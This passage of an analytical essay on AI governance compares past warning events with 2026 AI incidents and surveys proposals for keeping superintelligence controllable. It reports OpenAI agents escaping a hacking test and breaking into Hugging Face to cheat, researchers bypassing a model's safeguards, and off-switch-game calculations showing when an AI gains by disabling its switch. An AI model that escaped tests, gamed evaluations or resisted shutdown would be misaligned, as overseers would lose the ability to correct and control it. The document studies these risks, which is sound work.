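Many accounts credit the treaty's success to clear evidence. The National Security Archive (2024), which published declassified White House papers on the negotiations, says that the 1985 paper identified CFCs as the cause. But Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly, possibly with natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Benedick was arguing for acting on incomplete science, so this account suited him, but the dates support it. The international assessment that settled the question came out in March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed.

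Substitutes for CFCs were only partly ready. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified one in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Yet Benedick says the treaty's targets were beyond the best technology of 1987. By guaranteeing that the market for CFCs would shrink, the treaty made substitutes worth developing. Four months later, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington.

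Political support was also incomplete until very late. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed deep cuts in CFCs, and so did part of Ronald Reagan's cabinet, led by the interior secretary, Donald Hodel. In May 1987 Reagan's economic advisers calculated that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20% would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about a hundred times the costs. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every option the State Department supported.

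The National Security Archive calls the reason for Reagan's decision "something of a mystery". It points to the economists' study, lobbying by the secretary of state, George Shultz, and the weakness of conservatives in the administration during the Iran-Contra scandal. A forecaster who judged the politics in early June could reasonably have expected the American position to collapse.

### COVID-19

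COVID-19 killed millions of people and reached almost every country. The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, and governments had strengthened its reporting rules in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. In December 2021 they agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which they adopted on 20 May 2025 (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025).

After the treaty was adopted, countries still had to agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them, such as vaccines, before they could sign the treaty or bring it into force. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, report that developing countries wanted anyone who received a sample to sign a binding contract to share the benefits. In May 2026, WHO members agreed to take up to another year to settle the annex.

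The wait continued because countries that supply samples and countries that make vaccines wanted different terms, even though they already had proof that pandemics endanger them all. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and that dispute has added to the mistrust between the United States and China.

### Testing the five conditions

Researchers comparing these cases with AI have suggested that a warning event leads to an international agreement when five conditions hold:

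1. Existing institutions: a trusted body can bring governments together and draft a treaty.
2. Clear attribution: people can tell what caused the harm.
3. Harm across borders: several countries suffer directly.
4. Political alignment: governments' interests point the same way.
5. Available solutions: someone has already worked out a response.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Available solution | International result |
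|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Guidelines |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Source yes, explanation no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not until 1988 | Expected | Only at the end | Partly | Treaty in 28 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Treaty adopted in 2025, not open for signature in May 2026 |

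Harm across borders is the factor that best matches the outcomes. It was present or expected in all three cases that produced a treaty, and slight or absent in the other two. Clear attribution matches them least, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the cause of the harm was clear. After Three Mile Island, an available solution was not enough to produce a treaty. All five cases had an established institution, so we can't tell from them how much harder agreement would be without one.

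Political alignment is a nearly circular explanation for agreements between governments, because the best evidence that their interests were aligned is usually the agreement itself.

The larger problem is that there are only five cases. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and five cases can show at most five of them. The researchers also chose famous events and derived the conditions from the same events, so a good fit proves little. The list omits forgotten warnings, such as the Leningrad accident. And the cases are not independent, since Three Mile Island helped produce the guidelines that made the response to Chernobyl so fast.

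A fairer test would collect many warnings, including obscure ones, and ask people to rate the conditions without knowing what happened next. Mitchell (1995), in *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, gave his students at the University of Oregon a small version of this exercise, in which they saw a timeline of the ozone talks with the dates removed and had to say at which of five points theory would predict success. Until someone does this on a larger scale, the five conditions are more useful as a checklist of what might go wrong than for calculating the chance of a treaty.

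AI looks unpromising on that checklist. It has no equivalent of the IAEA, the leading powers are rivals, and investigators might struggle to tell whether a disaster was caused by the AI itself, the company running it or an attacker. Speed is another difficulty. Even the Chernobyl treaties took five months, and if technology advanced at ten times its historical pace, that would be enough time for more than four years' worth of progress.

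### Does AI need a disaster first?

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks these are the wrong cases to compare with AI. Politicians could wait for a nuclear accident before acting because it was unlikely to kill them, whereas a single AI disaster could kill everyone, including them. He expects leaders who understand this to treat AI as seriously as a possible war, without needing a catastrophe to convince them. Smaller events that draw attention, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, might be enough.

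His main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. Good evidence supports that part of the argument. The IAEA's *Decisive Years* quotes the physicist Niels Bohr calling for international control of the new weapons in 1944 and 1945, before the first test.

Restraint took much longer. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in 1953, partly to reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material. When the IAEA began work in 1957, none of its four intended tasks was likely to be carried out soon, according to Fischer in *Looking back*. The two countries spent years building up their arsenals before they began looking for common ground on arms control, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They signed their first such treaty, a partial ban on nuclear tests, in 1963. The history of nuclear weapons therefore supports Krueger's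 claim that leaders can recognise a mortal danger early, but the same leaders responded with an arms race and reached an agreement only after coming close to nuclear war.

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a warning works only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She doubts that even a deadly accident would otherwise teach the public much. She imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have made up their minds or lost interest.

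The ozone story contains an example of what Elmore has in mind. American and Japanese satellites had been measuring the Antarctic ozone layer, Benedick told the Senate, but their computers automatically discarded readings far below what existing models predicted, treating them as errors. Three Mile Island counts against the strongest form of Elmore's claim, because public fear of nuclear power rose at once and American regulators changed their rules. But those regulators had staff, legal powers and engineers who could trace the accident to a valve. Kingdon's view that an event needs an existing worry to build on also supports her.

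Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, think the clearest warning may never come. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI capable of wiping out humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to switch it off. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

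They also point out that a shock can serve whatever purpose people already had. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who had long wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq did so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. After COVID-19, governments did not ban the riskiest experiments on viruses, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause of the pandemic. Kingdon's account would predict both outcomes, because only one group had a plan and the power to carry it out when the window opened. A warning event could also advance AI safety if officials had plans for using it.

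A danger can grow without proportionate warning, as the damage to the ozone layer showed. Chlorine over Antarctica tripled with no visible effect, then ozone collapsed once the concentration passed about two parts per billion. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar pattern with AI, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

Their argument is strongest for an AI that judges its own chances correctly. A less capable AI might overestimate itself, try to escape human control and visibly fail. That is more likely if AI improves in small steps, because many systems would then be able to attempt an escape but not to succeed. If a fast intelligence explosion takes AI through that stage in a few weeks, people might see no failed attempt, or see one too late to negotiate anything.

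## How have governments and companies reacted to alarming AI?

Governments and AI companies had to respond to several alarming developments between June and November 2026. None came close to an intelligence explosion, but the responses are a small test of the claim that nobody can know how institutions would react. A fair test compares each response with what observers had expected, since almost anything looks obvious afterwards.

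### June: voluntary tests and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme with AI developers. Participating companies would give the government access to their most powerful new models for up to 30 days before letting other trusted partners use them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

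The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as broadly continuing the administration's policy of voluntary testing and partnership with industry. It also notes some gaps: developers could decline to take part, the order did not define the models it covered, and it provided no new funding.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay comparing slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous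 AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

Two days later, on Friday 12 June, the government restricted Amodei's own models. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

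The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. Officials can send one without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

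The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation meant to keep exports away from foreign military intelligence. That regulation applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. It was also unclear whether anyone had exported anything, because people who use Fable 5 send requests over the internet and get answers but never receive the model itself. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

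The government's best reply might be that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the existing rules do not treat a theoretical chance of extracting technology as handing it over. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

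The facts were disputed too. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the problem grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the problem minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the quick settlement is easier to explain if the problem was narrow.

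On 26 June Commerce let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

Informed observers could not tell how long the ban would last. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that both sides wanted it to end quickly, since a long ban would hurt Anthropic and could shake confidence in American AI. Yet on 20 June traders on prediction markets put the chance that access would return by 1 July at only 57%, according to a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

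The ban lasted 18 days, but the government kept a larger role in releases. Anthropic promised officials more early access to its models and safeguards. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. Rozenshtein had noted reports that the government did not plan export controls on other models with similar hacking ability. It did not need them, because OpenAI agreed to a request. Paubox reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the ban but warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

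### July: the break-in at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

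Safety researchers had warned of something like this for years, and people had often dismissed them as alarmist, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had more specific warnings. In August it admitted that its models had been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments for weeks before the attack, and that it had failed to act on these signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

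The June measures could not have prevented the break-in. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release OpenAI had limited two weeks earlier at the government's request. But limiting a model's release restricts which customers can use it, and the agents escaped during an internal test with the usual safeguards removed.

The White House did much less in July than its reaction in June would have led anyone to predict. On 23 July an official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Trump then said of the AI companies, "I don't want to restrict them". The July incident was a real attack on another company, but it led to no order comparable to June's worldwide withdrawal over a disputed flaw with no known victim.

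Several differences might explain this. Export controls are designed to keep technology away from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to an accident inside an American company. OpenAI had also admitted the problem and begun a joint investigation with Hugging Face, whereas Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing to cooperate. Politics may also have mattered, since the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

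Congress responded quickly, but only with proposals. On 22 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative, argued that the federal body that tests AI models needed more resources. A White House official agreed that more resources would help but said hiring was difficult, according to Whitford (2026) in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*. The next day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would place new duties on companies with the most advanced models, according to Yona in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. The timing was awkward for American diplomats. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just told them to push back against talk abroad of an American "kill switch", prompted by the June restrictions, according to an article on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's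 website.

Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, wrote to OpenAI asking for its logs of the incident. The company replied on 31 August without them, and Casar's office published a second letter calling the response "insufficient". Past disasters suggest five conditions for action. The break-in clearly met the one about attribution, because OpenAI itself had named the culprit, but that was not enough to produce binding rules quickly.

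Some consequences would have been very hard to predict. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, safeguards meant to stop hackers blocked its requests to leading American models because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used a Chinese model instead, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*.

### Company leaders ask to slow down

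In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate one. The signatories included senior leaders, such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as junior staff.

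On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should start slowing the improvement of their models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because of the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing contribution to AI research since about the summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved than OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

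His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, but the other two depended on competitors and governments.

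Other company leaders responded within days. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to bring in evaluators too, Elon Musk supported the proposal, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said its direction was correct. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed independent evaluators, but warned against leaving control to a handful of organisations. The plans for outside evaluators went ahead. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors.

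White notes, however, that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

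The American and Chinese governments rejected the idea almost immediately. Trump said on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", in the words of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

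China's objection was predictable from Amodei's essay. He wanted China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling it advanced chips, and he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world. Chinese leaders did not dismiss the risks altogether. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on preventing them. That leaves some room for an agreement, though probably not one designed to preserve an American lead. John Strand, the owner of a security company, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that each side would slow down only if it believed the other would too.

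### Lawsuits, bills and an unpublished framework

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed with one another to slow down by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had written in the essay that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and he had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Antitrust law protects customers from companies that conspire to limit supply, but it could also discourage companies from slowing down for safety.

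In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the field. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that by November Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

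California sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company admitted responsibility for the break-in. The state argued that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The warning signs OpenAI missed are likely to matter in the case, because they suggest the company could have foreseen at least this type of accident.

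Meanwhile, the federal government kept its AI testing framework secret. The agencies' deadline was 1 August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the June order had ruled out a formal one. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot judge whether the framework would help in an emergency.

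### What observers could have foreseen

| Reaction | Legal tool | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Existing export controls | 3 days after release | Lifted after 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol | None, a government request | At launch | OpenAI complied |
| AI Kill Switch Act | New legislation | 2 days after OpenAI's disclosure | Bill introduced |
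| Antitrust suit | Existing antitrust law | 6 days after Amodei's essay | Suit filed |
| California's suit | State lawsuit | 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure | Suit filed |
| Federal testing framework | Executive order | 60-day deadline | Unpublished five months after the order |

The measures that quickly took effect relied on powers officials already had or on companies' willingness to cooperate. A careful reader of the June order might have expected this, because its promise not to create a licence applied only to the voluntary scheme, and a standard clause at the end preserved every power agencies already held. After the withdrawal, and before Bloomberg published Commerce's letter on 16 June, commentators correctly guessed what kind of letter it was. Rivalry with China and slow legislation were also easy to predict, because both are long-standing features of American politics. Most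 of the experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations in the summer doubted that domestic institutions would keep up with AI.

The details were much harder to foresee. Few people reading about a voluntary scheme on 2 June would have expected a compulsory withdrawal ten days later. Fable 5 was also an unlikely target, since it had Anthropic's strongest safeguards yet, which the company had spent weeks testing with the government. The use of export controls was surprising too, because in May 2025 the administration had scrapped a rule that would have applied them to the weights of such models. Officials then had to stretch older rules to cover access to a model.

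General predictions like this can still be useful. A hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 could not have known the model would become unavailable on 12 June, but it could have guessed that officials might restrict a powerful new model at short notice, and arranged to switch to another one. Anthropic's older models, for example, kept working throughout.

Hindsight may still bias these judgements, because only a few people had published numerical forecasts that these events could test, and most of those forecasts were cautious. If traders gave an event a 57% chance, the outcome is very weak evidence of their skill.

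### A faster and larger shock

Governments' reliance on existing powers is probably the pattern most likely to recur in an intelligence explosion, because legislators would have even less time to create new ones. But the delays would do far more harm. If technology advanced at ten times its historical pace, six months' worth of progress would happen in the 18 days that Anthropic and the government took to settle their dispute.

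The June withdrawal also worked under easy conditions. Anthropic chose to obey, and it could shut both models off within hours because it controlled the computers they ran on. The government cannot use an export order to recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Such an order could also make an emergency worse. Anthropic's foreign staff initially lost access along with everyone else, and Rozenshtein points out that they might include the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce corrected this after two weeks, which was soon enough in June but might be too late in a crisis lasting only days.

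The effect of rivalry in a deadlier crisis is harder to predict. Trump and the Chinese government dismissed calls to slow down after incidents that had killed nobody, when falling behind could seem the greater danger. A disaster with many deaths might persuade both governments that they had more to fear from AI than from each other. It might also convince each that the other was to blame, as players in RAND's exercises sometimes assumed, and then the race would speed up. We can't tell from the events of 2026 which is more likely, because no government had to choose between beating its rival and preventing an immediate catastrophe.

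## Could people stay in control of something far more intelligent?

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched the model off within hours, and the model could not prevent it. A superintelligence might be able to prevent a shutdown. People would keep control of it only if it did not try to resist correction, or if it tried and failed.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, says nobody knows how to guarantee control. In Toronto in November 2026, he compared the task to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult", as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Three other leading AI researchers, Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, have each described a way people might stay in control.

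### People as the boss

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs AMI Labs. *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he expects AI to surpass people at everything, but expects each person to be the boss of a superintelligent staff. He argues that the drive to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. The Decoder reports his view that AI has no built-in need to survive, reproduce or compete for people's resources, and that people will dictate its goals.

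LeCun calls his proposed design objective-driven AI. Crest Africa quotes him as wanting to "hardwire the architecture" so that an AI can act only to complete objectives people have given it, within guardrails. For example, an AI told to book a flight would look for actions that end with a ticket, and a guardrail would rule out paying with a stranger's card. In an interview reposted by AIPressRoom, LeCun compared an AI without guardrails to a 1,000-horsepower car without brakes, but conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated the new design.

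Many people who fear superintelligence accept LeCun's premise that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Hinton also thinks that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different things. But if they are right, intelligence does not bring a wish to help either, so the outcome depends on the goals people manage to give the AI.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe two ways an AI can end up with the wrong goal. People may specify the goal badly, much as a loophole in a law lets someone obey its wording but defeat its purpose. Or they may specify it well, but the AI may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training and testing, so the difference would appear only after release.

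Even an AI with no drive to survive can resist being switched off, because almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to keep running. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. LeCun's guardrails would therefore have to block every way of avoiding shutdown, including ways the designers had not thought of.

LeCun also expects progress to be gradual. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. He said that no superhuman ruler could appear suddenly because AI advances step by step in many fields, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Aircraft became safe over decades, partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the cause. The same method could work for AI if early failures are survivable and leave time for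 repairs, but an intelligence explosion could remove that time.

### The off-switch game

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to build machines that are unsure what people want but know that people's behaviour is evidence of it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, presents the standard model of this idea as a game between a robot and a person.

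The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, without asking the person. It can propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims only to do what is best for the person, but it does not know exactly how much the plan is worth to her.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting alone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 on average. If the robot waits, and the person knows the plan's true value, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7 on average. The robot gains 6 by leaving its off switch alone, which is the expected harm the person prevents.

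In general, a robot that serves a perfectly rational person never does worse by deferring to her, and it does better whenever it thinks its plan could be good or bad, because it learns from her decision. This depends on the robot treating her use of the switch as a judgement about its plan. If lightning might trip the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing by leaving it exposed, and it would do at least as well by deciding itself whether to act or shut down.

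### Why deference fades

People are not perfectly rational, and a capable AI might have little doubt about its plans. Suppose the chance that the plan is bad falls to 0.01, and the person now makes the wrong call one time in ten, whether the plan is good or bad. Acting alone is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20, or 9.7. Deferring is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 20, or 8.89, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

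| Chance the plan is bad | Person's judgement | Acting alone | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never wrong | 1 | 7 |
| 30% | Wrong one time in ten | 1 | 5.7 |
| 1% | Never wrong | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 1% | Wrong one time in ten | 9.7 | 8.89 |

The robot stops deferring only if it is confident in its plan and the person is fallible. In that case, she rarely has a bad plan to catch but often blocks a good one. Catching bad plans gains only 0.18 on average, while blocking good ones loses 0.99. If she errs one time in ten, the robot stops deferring once it thinks the chance of a bad plan is below about 5%. If that chance is 1%, she has to be right about 98% of the time for the robot to keep deferring.

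Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is σ²*s* − |μ|*c*, where *s* measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the plan's true value and *c* is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of her judgement. It shrinks as the stakes (|μ|) rise and as she overrides the robot more often.

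Their example of an unreliable overseer is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows what it should do and the child cannot judge its driving, so giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Every adult might be just as unable to judge a superintelligence. It would become less uncertain about what people want as it kept learning, while its plans would become harder for people to assess, making their decisions about switching it off less reliable.

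Later work supports the basic result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the person's choice as a message about her preferences, and also finds that a robot too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to defer.

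### Is fading deference a fault?

Russell's side can reply that a helpful machine ought to behave this way, just as a self-driving car ought not to obey a toddler. If an AI really knows what people want, and a confused operator is about to make a terrible mistake, overriding the operator gives people more of what they want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a person's off switch is still useful even if the robot knows her preferences perfectly, because she may know facts that it does not. For example, a robot might know exactly how much its owner values arriving on time but not know that a bridge has collapsed. They advise designers to make an AI's doubt match its real chance of error, because too little doubt makes it hard to correct and too much makes it ineffective.

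This argument is a good defence of deference as a route to alignment, but a weaker one as a route to control, because control has to work even when the AI would prefer otherwise. In the off-switch game, the robot keeps the switch working only while it agrees that the switch is useful. The switch is useful when people know something the robot doesn't, which would seldom be true of a superintelligence.

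According to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an AI that is unsure what to aim for might let people shut it down because they know more about that than it does. But it could do better by observing people until it had learned all it could, and then it would have no more reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch first, learn what it needed, and then decide.

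An AI is even harder to correct if it is unsure about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and concludes that it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but is still unsure which colour that is. People could correct it about the colour, but if it gave no weight to the possibility that they don't want the paperclips, no protest would convince it otherwise. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a formal version of this argument by Ryan Carey, in which an AI that starts with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even in a framework designed to prevent that.

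Doubt can also make an AI less commercially valuable. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a robot more uncertain than its evidence justified, it did more to preserve its off switch but produced less value for its user, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A company racing its competitors would be tempted to make its AI less uncertain.

One alternative is to reward deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an AI +1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, and scores the usefulness of its work separately. If the first score always outweighs the second, the AI defers however sure it is. The proof applies to an AI that has these values, which developers would still need to instil through training. The paper also proves that accepting correction and being beneficial are logically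 independent, so an AI could obey every command to stop and still do harm when nobody gives one.

### An AI with no goals of its own

Bengio and colleagues would avoid the problem by building an AI that does not pursue goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked about a new drug, it might estimate a 3% chance of liver damage and explain why, but it would not try to get the drug approved.

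They suggest that Scientist AI could help human researchers, assist in building safer superintelligent systems later, and act as a guardrail on AI agents, which, unlike Scientist AI, pursue goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was above a limit people had chosen. To prevent its predictions from influencing events, as a published election forecast might, people could ask it what would happen in an imagined world where Scientist AI did not exist.

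Bengio and colleagues expect this kind of system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and extra computing power brings the system closer to it. They cite evidence that existing systems, by contrast, become more prone to deceive as developers train them with more computing power.

A guardrail would need extremely low error rates. Suppose it allows actions with up to a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and agents take a million actions at that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The guardrail would also have to predict the results of plans made by an agent that might be more intelligent than the guardrail itself.

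People could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and having a simple program carry out the answer. Bengio and colleagues propose restrictions to stop agency from emerging inside the system, but they recognise that some people may choose to build dangerous agents anyway. Bengio launched an organisation called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to develop the idea. It was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

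### What computability theory rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents the most formal argument against control. It proves that nobody can write a checker that, given any program and its input, always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people.

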